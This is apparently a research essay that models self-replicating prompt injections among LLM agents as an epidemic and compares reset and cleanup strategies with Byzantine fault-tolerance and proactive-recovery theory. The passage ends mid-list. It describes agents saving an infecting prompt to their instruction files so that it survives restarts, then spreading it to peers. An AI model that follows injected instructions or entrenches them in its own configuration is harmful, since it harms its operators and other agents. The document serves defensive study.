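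According to *Bad Memory* (2026), the coding and personal agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all load plain-text instruction files at the start of a session and can edit them. If an infected agent saves the prompt that infected it in such a file, a restart clears the conversation but loads the prompt again. The model may then give the prompt more weight than before, because it now appears alongside the owner's instructions.

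*AgentWorm* tested whether the prompt survives restarts, running ten trials for each combination of three infection routes and three harmful tasks. After five restarts, the prompt was still in the agent's configuration file in all 90 trials, so the chance of recovering within five restarts is probably below about 3%.

That result comes from Minimax-M2.5, the most susceptible of the five models, and does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, deleted a prompt that researchers had written into its instructions. But for a susceptible model, an operator should assume that restarts add almost nothing to the recovery rate.

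The infected agents carried out the harmful task after 78–90% of restarts on average, depending on the route, so the prompt may still be in place even if an agent does no visible harm after a restart.

The same storage also makes a first infection more likely over time. If each write has a chance w of saving a poisoned entry and nobody detects or deletes anything, *Contextual Agentic Memory* gives the chance that an agent has saved at least one poisoned entry after N writes as 1 − (1 − w)^N. If w is one in a thousand, that chance reaches 63% after a thousand writes.

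A restart cleans an agent if it also restores the agent's files, as the sealed container in *AgentWorm* did. The infection then lasts at most one session. Sessions in those trials lasted one turn, so the result doesn't show how many other agents an infected agent might infect during a session that runs all day.

Without a container, an operator has to find the harmful entry, which may look harmless. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from writing to later use and repair, describes a memory system that stores a temporary instruction without its date, so the instruction looks like a permanent rule and causes errors until someone corrects it. Every combination of agent program and language model in the benchmark was vulnerable to memory attacks. Wiping all memory removes the harmful entry without a search, but it also deletes what the agent has legitimately learned.

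### How much cleanup AgentWorm's equations require

The projection for 40,000 agents in *AgentWorm* relies entirely on operators, who clean either 5% or 50% of infected agents in each cycle.

The paper converts these shares into continuous rates. If each infected agent infects kp = 2 others per cycle, one infection becomes three, a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, per cycle. In general, the infection rate is β = ln(1 + kp). If operators clean a share q of infected agents per cycle, the recovery rate is γ = −ln(1 − q), which is 0.69 when q is one half. The endemic level is still 1 − γ/β, which here is 1 − 0.69/1.10 = 37%.

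The same equations give the cleanup share that any target requires. Keeping the endemic level within one third means that γ must be at least two thirds of β:

q ≥ 1 − (1 + kp)^(−2/3)

Ending the outbreak means that γ must be at least as large as β:

q ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + kp)

The table applies these formulas to the success rates that *AgentWorm* measured, with its assumed five contacts per cycle.

| Model | New infections per cycle (kp) | Infected if 5% cleaned | Infected if 50% cleaned | Cleanup needed for a one-third limit | Cleanup needed to end the outbreak |
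|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% | 52% | 67% |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super | 2.8 | 96% | 48% | 59% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 97% | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% | 67% | 81% |

For Kimi-K2.5, the faster of the paper's two cleanup rates, 50% of infected agents per cycle, therefore narrowly misses the one-third limit. A rate of 52% would meet it on average, though a small group would need a higher rate to allow for chance.

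These shares also limit how long infections can last. To end the outbreak, the average infection can last at most 0.9 cycles with Kimi-K2.5 and 0.6 cycles with Minimax-M2.5. That is about 22 hours and 15 hours if a cycle is a day, or 55 minutes and 36 minutes if agents make their five contacts in an hour. These times start at the moment of infection, so they include the time it takes to notice the infection.

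*AgentWorm*'s equations show that, at five contacts per cycle, cleaning half of infected agents each cycle is too slow, but cleaning 81% would end the outbreak with any of the five models. At one contact per cycle, cleaning half is enough. The equations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise".

The conclusion is easier to defend as a practical warning. OpenClaw agents run on their owners' machines, so no single operator can clean them all. An average cleanup rate also doesn't show how many owners never check their agents. If a fifth of owners never clean their agents, all of those agents eventually become infected and stay infected, however quickly other owners clean theirs. Those agents alone would not exceed a one-third bound, but they would make eradication impossible and keep infecting others.

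### When cleaning comes too late

The equations also assume that operators can clean an agent at any time after its infection, even within the same cycle. This assumption matters more than the exact percentages.

Suppose ten agents are infected at the start of a cycle and each infects two others, so 30 are infected by the end. If the operator then cleans two thirds of the 30, ten remain and the infection has stopped growing. But if the operator works from a list drawn up at the start of the cycle, the 20 new infections are not on it. Cleaning all ten agents on the list still leaves 20 infected, twice as many as at the start.

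While infection is rare, each infected agent at the start of a cycle leaves this many at the end:

- **If cleanup reaches new infections too:** (1 + kp)(1 − q). This is below 1 if q is greater than kp/(1 + kp), which is the condition for ending the outbreak given above.
- **If new infections have to wait until the next cycle:** kp + (1 − q). This is below 1 only if q is greater than kp. No operator can clean more than 100% of infected agents, so when kp is above 1, no cleanup share ends the outbreak.

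In the second case, every agent has a full cycle to spread the prompt, so R0 can't fall below kp. With kp = 2, cleaning every agent on the list in every cycle would still leave roughly a third to a half of all agents infected, depending on how often infected agents contact the same targets. The paper's conclusion about cleanup would then hold for eradication in all five models.

Which case applies depends on how quickly infections are detected relative to how quickly agents exchange messages. An infected agent in *AgentWorm* can pass the prompt on in its next reply, so a person who reviews alerts each morning will always have an outdated list of infected agents. More thorough cleaning would not solve this, but checking more often would help, as would limiting how many others an agent can contact between checks, since this lowers kp.

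The opposite approach is to check agents before they speak. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* does this in the image-sharing population from Agent Smith. Before each real chat, an agent rehearses several conversations with itself, playing a different character in each. A healthy agent varies its images and what it says, but an infected one keeps returning to the attacker's image. If the infection seems recent, the agent deletes its newest image and chat record. If it seems older, the agent repeatedly splits its album in half, tests the halves and removes the suspicious part.

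In populations of 128 agents with four seeds, no more than seven agents were ever counted as infected. In two of the attack settings, the test caught 92–96% of infected agents, which is enough to explain the low count. An infected agent asks questions in half of the rounds, so it infects at most 0.5 others per round on average. If each check before a chat independently catches at least 92% of infections, R0 is at most about 0.04.

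Checking this often requires every agent to run the rehearsals in every round. About 7% of healthy agents failed the test in those two settings, so in a healthy population of 128, roughly nine agents per round would lose some memory unnecessarily. The test also relies on infected agents becoming repetitive, so it might miss a text prompt that leaves an agent's ordinary work unchanged.

### A cure that spreads from agent to agent

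An operator who controls only a few agents cannot clean the rest directly. *Cowpox* therefore uses a cure that spreads in the same way as the infection. A few protected agents check their own output for signs of the attacker's image. An agent that finds such signs produces the cure, a harmless image that ranks above the attacker's when other agents search their albums. An infected agent that receives the cure starts to pick it instead of the attacker's image, and passes the cure on.

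The detector doesn't have to be very accurate, because the protected agents encounter the attacker's image repeatedly and one successful detection is enough to start the cure spreading. In a single pass, the detector misjudged about 15% of the outputs in a test set.

Recovery through contact changes the equations. Let s, i and c be the shares of agents that are susceptible, infected and cured, and ignore forgetting for the moment. In a chat between a questioner and an answerer, p is the chance that an infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer, δ the chance that a cured questioner protects a susceptible one, ε the chance that a cured questioner cures an infected one, and η the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured one. Then:

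- di/dt = ½[p·i·s − (ε − η)·i·c]
- dc/dt = ½[δ·c·s + (ε − η)·i·c]

In the first equation, an infected agent recovers at a rate of ½(ε − η)c instead of a constant rate γ. This rate is close to zero at the start, when hardly any agents have the cure, and rises as the cure spreads. *Cowpox* proves that the infection eventually disappears if ε is greater than η, that is, if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the infection converts cured ones.

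This condition does not determine how high the infection peaks. The infection grows as long as p·s is larger than (ε − η)·c. If p equals ε − η, it grows until cured agents outnumber susceptible ones, and by then it may have reached much of the population.

In the experiments with four protected agents among 128, infection peaked at 55–78%, depending on the attack and the type of cure, and fell to 0–3% by round 50. Without protection, it peaked at 99–100% and stayed high. A group of 128 can tolerate at most 42 Byzantine faults, or 33%, so in every outbreak the cure brought infection down only after it had passed that limit. With 16 protected agents, one in eight, the peak was still nearly 40%.

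A limit on how many agents are ever infected did even worse. By round 32, between 84% and 92% of agents had been infected at least once, and in the reruns reported in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, the cumulative share under *Cowpox* often approached 100%. If each infection leaks a signing key, the cure arrives after nearly every agent's key has leaked.

The proof also assumes that agents never forget the cure, but in the experiments they could, which made them susceptible again. Smaller albums lowered the peak of the infection, because agents also lost the attacker's image sooner, but raised the number of agents ever infected. Once the infection is gone, the cure itself behaves like an SIS infection. If agents lose it at a constant rate γ, it survives only if δ/2 is greater than γ, and even then a fraction 2γ/δ of agents is unprotected at any time.

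The cure gave some lasting protection. When an attacker released a new image at round 65, designed to outrank the cure, the second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* argues that the cured agents haven't really recovered, since they now all favour the same harmless image and their conversations lose variety. This matters less for a fault bound than infection does, because an agent with repetitive conversations can still follow a protocol correctly. But agents that all look at the same image are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

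### Cleaning faster or protecting more agents

An operator who immunises agents in advance does not have to detect infections faster than they spread. Suppose p is 0.5, each infected agent has five contacts per cycle, and an infection lasts one cycle on average. R0 is then 2.5. The operator can end the outbreak by making 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of agents immune, or by cleaning agents 2.5 times faster, so that the average infection lasts 0.4 cycles.

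The effects of immunisation and faster cleaning multiply. If a share v of agents is immune, R0 falls to 2.5(1 − v), so an operator who has immunised 30% needs to clean only 1.75 times faster. If the limit is on the share currently infected, the endemic level becomes 1 − v − 1/R0, where R0 is the value before immunisation. The table uses this formula to show how much immunity different cleaning speeds require.

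| Average infection, in cycles | R0 with no immune agents | Immune share needed to end the outbreak | Immune share needed for a one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 5 | 80% | 47% |
| 20 | 50 | 98% | 65% |

If cleanup is slow, nearly every agent must be immune for an outbreak to end. But keeping infections within a one-third limit never requires more than two thirds of agents to be immune, since at most one third can then be infected even with no cleanup.

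Immunity can also end an outbreak when operators can't find infections soon enough. If every infection lasts exactly one cycle before they find it, R0 stays at 2.5 however thoroughly they clean, but the outbreak still ends if more than 60% of agents are immune. But operators have to know in advance what protects an agent, and a warning that works on one model and prompt may fail on another. Wiping an agent's memory and files works even against prompts that nobody has seen before, as long as something triggers the wipe.

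### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long real operators take to notice and clean an infected agent. The 5% and 50% in *AgentWorm* are assumptions. *Cowpox* and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* measure time in simulated chat rounds, which have no fixed length in minutes.

The closest figure comes from *MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025), which adapts the engineering measure "mean time to recovery" to groups of agents. In 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.2 seconds, and 90% took less than 10.7 seconds. But the fault was a simulated lapse in reasoning, which the software flagged when a document search returned a poor match, and the delays in deciding and acting were also simulated. Recoveries that needed a person's approval took a median of 12 seconds, but most real approvals would take longer. The measure also excludes the time before the system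 detects a fault. An infected agent spreads the prompt during that time, which may be most of the period it is infected.

To estimate γ, researchers would have to infect agents without telling their operators, then record when the operators noticed and when the last copy of the prompt was gone. Until such data exist, an operator can limit how long an infection lasts by restoring every agent from a clean copy on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Some replicated systems do this with their machines.

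## Fault bounds that already allow for recovery

Chu objects to classical fault bounds because the number of compromised agents changes as an infection spreads. Researchers in distributed computing have worked on a version of this problem since 1991. In their models, f limits the number of machines that are faulty within a short window of time, rather than the total that ever fail. If machines recover quickly enough, the guarantee holds even if an attacker takes over every machine at one time or another. These results may not apply to self-replicating prompts, because the models assume a limit on the attacker that an epidemic may exceed. But combining the models with the epidemic threshold shows how often an operator has to reset agents.

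### An attacker who moves between machines

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the mobile adversary, an attacker who can move between machines but never controls more than a fixed number at once. In the paper's model, n machines exchange messages in rounds, and the attacker has t "pebbles", where t is a fixed share of n. At the start of each round, the attacker may place the pebbles on any t machines. A pebble gives full control of a machine, including everything in its memory. A machine reboots in the round after the attacker moves its pebble away, but never while the pebble stays, so the attacker in effect chooses which infections anyone detects.

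Rebooting erases the machine's working memory and loads a fresh copy of its program from read-only memory. It also supplies new random numbers, so an attacker who has read the old memory can't predict the machine's later choices. But it doesn't restore the machine's data. Without another way to recover it, the network would lose all its data once every machine had rebooted. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore split the data into pieces held by different machines, and when one machine reboots, the others give it its current piece.

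An attacker who keeps moving could still collect enough pieces to reconstruct a secret. To prevent this, the machines regularly replace the pieces with new ones that encode the same data, and erase the old ones. Pieces stolen before and after a replacement can't be combined. A group that splits its signing key this way can keep it secret even if the attacker eventually breaks into every machine.

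This protection lowers the fault bound, because replacing the pieces takes several rounds and the machines that the attacker visits during those rounds must remain a minority. If a replacement took five rounds, the system could tolerate an attacker that held less than a tenth of the machines at a time.

### What the 1991 model assumes about rates

Ostrovsky and Yung assume that infection spreads no faster than machines recover, because otherwise it would eventually reach the entire system, "which is a hopeless case". Yet to support this assumption, they cite a study of computer viruses by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, in which infections grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the machines.

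The two statements are compatible if "rate" means the total number of machines infected or cleaned per round. These totals are equal at the SIS endemic level, where more than f machines may be infected.

### Machines that have just recovered

A machine that the attacker has just left runs the right program, but its memory may still contain false data. In *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016) worked out how many extra machines are needed to tolerate this when the machines only have to end up with nearly the same number. An earlier formula for this task requires n > 3a + 2s + b, where n is the total number of machines, a machines may tell different lies to different peers, s machines tell everyone the same lie, and b machines fail in a way that everyone notices.

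If the attacker can move every round, f machines are under control and up to f others have just recovered. The limit depends on how the recovered machines behave:

- **They know they were infected and stay silent for a round.** Then a = f and b = f, so n must be greater than 4f.
- **They don't know, and send everyone the same wrong value.** Then a = f and s = f, so n must be greater than 5f.
- **They send conflicting messages that the attacker left behind.** Then a = 2f, so n must be greater than 6f.

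The same three limits apply to exact agreement. In a group of 100, they reduce f from 33 to 24, 19 or 16. For a large population, the highest R0 at which the SIS endemic level stays within the bound falls from 1.5 to 1.33, 1.25 or 1.2. Scheduled restarts help, because an agent that has just restarted can detect the restart and send no messages until it has checked its data.

The limits are even stricter if the attacker doesn't have to wait for the end of a round. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchrononized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2017) studies machines that keep copies of a shared value. If the attacker may leave a machine after a single message delay and recovered machines can't detect that they were infected, the group needs 12f + 1 machines to tolerate f faults. If the attacker stays for at least two message delays and recovered machines can detect it, 4f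 + 1 are enough. A group of 100 machines can therefore tolerate 8 faults in the first case and 24 in the second.

### Resetting machines that nobody suspects

Castro and Liskov's 1999 protocol works only if fewer than one third of the machines fail during the system's whole life. Their 2002 paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, adds scheduled resets. With these, the system tolerates any number of failures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than one third of the machines fail within a "window of vulnerability", which can be as short as a few minutes.

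The recovery is proactive because every machine resets on schedule, even if it seems healthy. This also deals with another of Chu's objections, that agents may turn faulty gradually and escape detection, since a scheduled reset doesn't require anyone to notice the fault.

A reset has four main steps:

1. A hardware timer interrupts the machine and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory.
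2. The recovery program saves the machine's data and restarts it with a verified copy of the software.
3. The machine and its peers change the keys that authenticate their messages, so that an attacker who copied the old keys can't impersonate anyone.
4. The machine compares its data with the other machines' copies and fetches whatever is missing or corrupt.

The machine keeps its data through the restart because it may never have been infected. Wiping a healthy machine would create a new fault, which could push the number of faults over the bound.

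The length of the window is Tv = 2Tk + Tr, where Tr is the longest time between a machine's failure and its recovery, and Tk is the longest time between key changes. Key changes limit the damage from votes that machines cast while faulty. Each machine discards incomplete sets of votes when it changes its keys, so the votes in any set were cast within 2Tk of each other. Because keys can change every 15 seconds, Tr usually makes up most of the window.

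Tr depends mainly on how long a reset takes. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov reset at most f machines at a time, so a group of 3f + 1 needs four batches, and the time between a machine's resets is at least four times as long as one reset. If a reset takes a minute, each machine resets every four minutes. A machine that fails just after a reset may stay faulty for about five minutes, until its next reset finishes, which makes the window about five and a half minutes. In tests with four machines, Castro and Liskov achieved windows of 2 to 10 minutes with little effect on response times.

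An attacker can lengthen the window by flooding the network, which slows recovery. Machines can time one another's resets and alert an administrator if a reset takes too long. But scheduled resets help mainly against attacks that take longer than the window to succeed, so they may not help much against a prompt that spreads within minutes.

### Counting the machines that are restarting

A restarting machine can't vote, so frequent resets use up some of the group's spare capacity. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, showed that if f machines may fail between resets and k machines reset at once, the group needs n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1. This follows from the same quorum arithmetic as the one-third limit, but with smaller quorums. A quorum can have at most n − f − k members, because the group must be able to proceed without the faulty and restarting machines. Two such quorums share at least n −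 2f − 2k members, which must be greater than f.

A group that tolerates one fault and resets one machine at a time therefore needs six machines instead of four.

With only 3f + 1 machines, the group never makes conflicting decisions, but it may stop if f faulty machines stay silent while a healthy one restarts, because too few are left for a quorum. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues estimate in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* that the worst delay could last hours in a system with a large database, because the restarted machine may have to copy the data from the others. With 3f + 2k + 1 machines, they estimate that the worst delay is under a second.

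Resetting only a few machines at once also limits how often each can reset. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, point out that resetting n machines k at a time takes n/k batches, rounded up, so the time between resets of the same machine is at least the number of batches times the duration of one reset.

Sousa and colleagues also let machines request an extra reset for a suspect. The request needs f + 1 accusers, so that at least one is honest. They expect this method to work well against viruses and worms, which have little intelligence for avoiding detection. It would probably work less well against an infected agent that keeps doing its normal job.

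### What an epidemic changes

All these models limit how many machines the attacker can hold at once or take over within a time window. Bonomi and colleagues, who call the attacker's intruders "agents", state in their storage paper that "Byzantine agents do not replicate while moving". A self-replicating prompt replicates when it spreads, since the first AI agent remains infected after it infects a second.

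Sousa's thesis lists four ways proactive recovery can fail. One is an attacker who compromises machines faster than they recover. The thesis offers solutions to the other three but treats this one as unsolvable, because it violates the basic assumption about the attacker's power. Sousa's prototype for protecting secrets could tolerate any number of intrusions, provided they came no faster than one per second.

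A fixed rate is a reasonable assumption for an attacker with fixed resources. In an epidemic, however, the number of new infections in a window depends on how many agents were infected when it began, so the operator can't choose f from β and the window length alone.

### How often to reset agents

The epidemic threshold fills this gap by showing how short the reset period must be for an infection to die out. Suppose the operator fully resets every agent once per period T, at staggered times, and infected agents choose their contacts without regard to the schedule. Then:

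- A newly infected agent may be at any point in its cycle, so on average T/2 remains until its next reset.
- It causes β new infections per hour until then, so R0 = βT/2.
- R0 is below 1 if T is less than 2/β.

With β = 0.5 per hour, T must be below four hours. For the rates projected in *AgentWorm*, the limit on T is about 1.8 cycles for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.2 for Minimax-M2.5, each twice the average infection time calculated earlier.

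A one-third bound allows a longer period, but not the six hours that an R0 of 1.5 would suggest. When infection is common, the agents that are still susceptible are mostly those that restarted recently. They have most of the period ahead of them, so new infections last longer than T/2 on average. If the infected share is steady at i, each susceptible agent catches the infection at a rate of βi, and an agent that restarted u hours ago is infected with probability 1 − exp(−βiu). Averaging over the whole period gives:

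i = 1 − (1 − exp(−βiT))/(βiT)

With T at six hours, this gives an infected share of 45%, not 33%. For each of three goals, the table shows the longest period that meets it, assuming a large population and steady infection rates.

| Goal | Highest R0 | Longest period at β = 0.5 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every outbreak dies out | 1 | 4.0 hours |
| At most one third of agents become infected within any period T | 1.15 | 4.6 hours |
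| At most one third of agents are infected at once | 1.31 | 5.2 hours |

The middle row is closest to Castro and Liskov's condition, although their window is slightly longer than T. The differences between the rows are small, so an operator who can meet the one-third limit can usually end the outbreak by resetting slightly more often.

An attacker who knows the schedule can infect agents just after they restart. Each infection then lasts for nearly the whole period, so R0 is close to βT and the limit falls to two hours. The same could happen by accident if restarted agents contact other agents to catch up on work. Resetting agents at random times would prevent an attacker from timing infections this way, but the average interval between resets would still have to be below two hours, because an infection would last one full interval on average.

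Resetting all agents at the same time would end an outbreak at any R0 if no copy of the prompt survived elsewhere. But the group couldn't work during the reset, and a new seed could still infect many agents before the next reset.

Staggered resets keep the group running but lower the fault bound. The next table combines this reduction with the derivation for a group of 100 agents. It assumes that a reset takes 150 seconds, as in an example from Sousa and colleagues, and that the operator resets agents as often as possible.

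| Agents reset at once (k) | Faults tolerated (f) | Shortest period | R0 at β = 0.5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 1.04 |
| 2 | 31 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 0.52 |
| 5 | 29 | 50 minutes | 0.21 |
| 10 | 26 | 25 minutes | 0.10 |

Resetting one agent at a time is slightly too slow to end the outbreak. Resetting two at a time halves R0 and lowers the bound by only one fault. Beyond about five at a time, R0 is so low that resetting more agents at once mostly reduces f.

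### When a reset fails to clean an agent

The derivation assumes that every reset removes the infection. Suppose instead that a share m of resets leave an infected agent infected, or that the agent catches the prompt again immediately. Each failed reset adds a full period T to the infection, which then lasts T/2 + Tm/(1 − m) on average. R0 is below 1 only if:

T < 2(1 − m)/(β(1 + m))

The four-hour limit falls to 2 hours 40 minutes if one reset in five fails, and to 1 hour 20 minutes if half of them fail.

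A reset can fail if the restart image isn't clean. Platania and colleagues restart machines from a read-only disc that holds the operating system and the program. For a language-model agent, the clean image must also include its instruction files and memory, since a malicious prompt saved there survives an ordinary restart. Healthy replicated machines all hold the same data and can check their copies against each other, but agents in different roles keep different notes, so there is no second copy to check. The operator has to discard everything an agent has learned since its last trusted snapshot or risk restoring the prompt.

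An infected agent must also be unable to delay its reset. Sousa showed that no fault bound can be guaranteed in a fully asynchronous system, where nothing limits how slowly machines run or messages arrive. A compromised machine could slow its own clock and delay its recovery while the attacker takes over others. Sousa and colleagues' prototype therefore used a trusted component with its own network to control the resets. This component ran outside the virtual machine it reset and cut that machine's virtual power, instead of asking a possibly compromised system to shut down. An agent's tools should likewise have no access to its reset timer. If infected agents could stretch the reset period from three hours to five, R0 would rise from 0.75 to 1.25 at β = 0.5.

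Even a complete reset, done on time, fails if the agent then reads the prompt again in shared storage. Comparing copies detects altered data, but not harmful text that the group stored correctly. If the group has agreed to keep a document that contains the prompt, every correct copy contains it, and a restarted agent will restore it. If every restarted agent reads the document and adopts the prompt, m is 1 and no reset period is short enough.

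## When the messages used to reach agreement can carry the infection

A group normally tolerates more faults when it has more members. But members reach agreement by sending each other messages, and a language-model agent can catch a self-replicating prompt from a message. If so, each added member raises the reproduction number, R0, along with the fault bound. Votes in a fixed format remove most of this risk, but agents still have to read what they are voting on, which can also contain the prompt.

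### A message that changes its reader

In a classical protocol, a faulty machine can send false messages that cause a correct machine to record a false value, but the correct machine keeps running its own program. It treats each message as data, checks the signature and counts the vote. The proofs depend on this because they assume that the protocol's own messages never add to the number of faulty machines.

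A language-model agent uses the same model to read a peer's message and to decide what to do next. If a vote arrives with a paragraph of reasons, that paragraph may contain instructions, which the agent may follow and repeat in its next vote.

Suppose that in every round each agent sends its vote and its reasons to all the others. Each message from an infected agent has a 5% chance of infecting its reader (p = 0.05), and an infected agent has a 10% chance of recovering per round (γ = 0.1). These rates are invented. In a group of n agents, each infected agent reaches n − 1 others per round, so R0 = (n − 1)p/γ. The smallest group that tolerates f faults has n = 3f + 1 members, so its R0 is 3fp/γ, which rises in direct proportion to f.

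| Group size (n) | Faults tolerated (f) | R0 at p = 5% | Highest p that keeps R0 at 1 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.3% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 4 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 33 | 49.5 | 0.1% |

In the group of four, one infected agent has a 62% chance of infecting a peer before it recovers, and two infected agents exceed the group's bound of one. In the group of 31, one infected agent has about a 97% chance of starting an outbreak that exceeds the bound of ten, typically within three or four rounds. So although the larger group can tolerate ten faulty agents that don't infect others, a single infectious agent is more likely to push it past its bound.

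In a fixed group, R0 overstates how many peers an infected agent directly infects, because the agent keeps writing to the same ones. At these rates, it directly infects about a third of them, which is one of three peers or ten of 30. But in the group of 31, these infections initially occur ten times as fast, and each newly infected agent also has 30 peers to write to.

An infection chance of 5% per message is not especially high. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* estimates this chance, p, from published tests of prompt injection. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them 29.6% of the time. If an infected agent sends only one message before it recovers, R0 exceeds 1 when at least ten agents read that message at the 10.7% rate, or at least four at the 29.6% rate. With 20 readers and the 10.7%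 rate, a single infected agent has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak. These are upper estimates, because an agent may follow an instruction without passing it on, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

### Votes in a fixed format

An operator can avoid most of this by keeping incoming votes away from the language models. Each agent decides yes or no, and ordinary code adds the round number, a short fingerprint of the proposal and a signature. Code on the receiving side counts the votes and gives the receiving agent's model only the result. A yes or no is too short to contain a prompt, so p is practically zero for votes, however many agents take part.

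Moving protocol steps into code also seems to help agents agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that agents prompted to reach agreement could fail even where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm would succeed. Giving them more rounds or changing the randomness of their outputs did not solve the problem. Wrapping the agents in classical filters, which typically discard the most extreme values before an agent updates its own, improved agreement. How much the filters helped depended on how robust the network of links already was.

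The proposal itself is harder to reduce to a fixed format, because agents have to read the invoice and the case for paying it to judge whether a payment is proper. Suppose that a different agent, chosen at random, writes the proposal each round and everyone else replies with a bare vote. Each agent then sends free text to n − 1 others once every n rounds, or just under one message per round on average. With the same rates, R0 is just under 0.5 at any group size, compared with 15 for the group of 31 when every vote carries reasons. Fixed formats can therefore keep an infection below the threshold if p for a proposal is no higher than γ, although one infected proposal still reaches everyone at once.

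*Semantic Quorum Assurance* goes further and isolates the voters from each other. Its validators are agents that judge proposed changes to cloud systems, and each runs in a separate container without network access. After a validator returns a signed vote record, the system destroys its container. No validator can infect another, and a hijacked one lasts for a single vote. But the paper's threat model includes instructions hidden in the proposal or its supporting evidence, which all the validators have to read.

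Limiting agents to yes-or-no votes also prevents them from improving their answers by learning from each other's reasoning. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, measured this improvement in groups of seven agents, one of them adversarial. On 500 mathematics problems, the weaker honest agents (Qwen2.5-1.5B) improved from 42–44% correct to 55–60% after six rounds of reading and revising, while the stronger ones (Qwen3-4B) gained about three percentage points.

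Agents lose less by giving up free-text discussion when they are already good at the task. In another of these experiments, honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol started with every answer right, so discussion could not improve their accuracy, and it fell to 93%. Niu and colleagues also cite studies in which debate between agents did not consistently beat simple voting. A reasonable policy is to allow free text where agents need each other's reasons to get the answer right, and to keep it out of the group's binding vote.

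### Networks in which some agents spread more than others

The formula (n − 1)p/γ assumes that all agents have the same contacts. When their contacts differ, a next-generation matrix replaces the single R0. The matrix has one row and one column for each type of agent. Each entry is the average number of agents of the column's type that one infected agent of the row's type infects before it recovers. Multiplying the current numbers of infected agents of each type by the matrix gives the expected numbers in the next generation of infections.

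After a few generations the mix of types settles, and the total grows or shrinks by a constant factor each generation. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, called its spectral radius. It serves as R0, with the same threshold of 1. The earlier calculation for coordinators and workers, in which R0 per step was the square root of 0.8, is a simple case.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with two types of agents. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents use tools and read some of what the networked agents produce. The numbers in the example are synthetic and chosen to illustrate the method.

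| Infected agent | Networked agents it infects | Isolated agents it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither type could sustain an infection alone, because a networked agent infects only 0.75 others of its type and an isolated one only 0.45, but the two types together can. Starting from one infected networked agent, the expected sizes of the next three generations are 1.15, 1.26 and 1.38. Growth settles at about 9% per generation, corresponding to a spectral radius of 1.092.

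The growth comes from infections that leave one type and return. An infected networked agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 infections among networked agents, counting itself, and these infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of those leads to 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.8 infections among isolated agents, which infect 0.55 networked agents apiece. The loop brings back 1.6 networked infections for every one that started it. In general, if a and d are the entries within each type (both below 1) and b and c the entries between types, the infection can grow when:

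bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

An operator could bring the spectral radius below 1 by lowering only the 0.55 entry to less than 0.34, for example by checking the files that networked agents import from isolated ones. Matsuoka's remedy lowers all four entries through isolated messaging, quarantined imports, unchangeable settings and faster removal, which reduces the radius to 0.381.

The same method shows that R0 depends heavily on who receives the messages. If 30 agents send their reasons to one permanent coordinator, which writes back to all of them, again with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, an infected coordinator infects 15 agents by the usual count and an infected member infects 0.5 coordinators. R0 is then the square root of 15 × 0.5, or about 2.7. If the coordinator is instead chosen at random each round, the group sends the same number of messages but R0 is only 0.97. R0 is higher with a permanent coordinator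 because the agent most likely to catch the infection is also the one that can spread it to the most agents. Rotation loses this benefit if coordinators forward other agents' text, since an infected message could then reach everyone in one round.

Only the threshold carries over to uneven networks. The formula for the endemic level, 1 − 1/R0, assumes a well-mixed population, so an R0 of 1.5 no longer means that one third of the agents stay infected.

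### Enough links to be accurate, few enough to contain an error

Limiting contacts lowers R0, but agents need some contact to correct each other's mistakes. In July 2026, Niu and colleagues proved when a network can limit contagion and still correct mistakes. Their reliability–contagion theorem concerns a false claim that spreads between agents, but the mathematics also applies to a prompt that spreads between them.

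Each agent has an answer that is more likely right than wrong. It receives one answer from every agent it is linked to and adopts the majority answer. More links make the majority more reliable, so an accuracy target sets a minimum number of links per agent, k*.

On the containment side, each link passes on the false claim an average of x times during one infection, where x is the number of exposures per link multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. R0 is then x times the spectral radius of the network's table of links. That radius is never smaller than the average number of links per agent, which in turn is at least k* in any network that is accurate enough. Two results follow:

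- If x × k* is 1 or more, every sufficiently accurate network also lets the claim spread.
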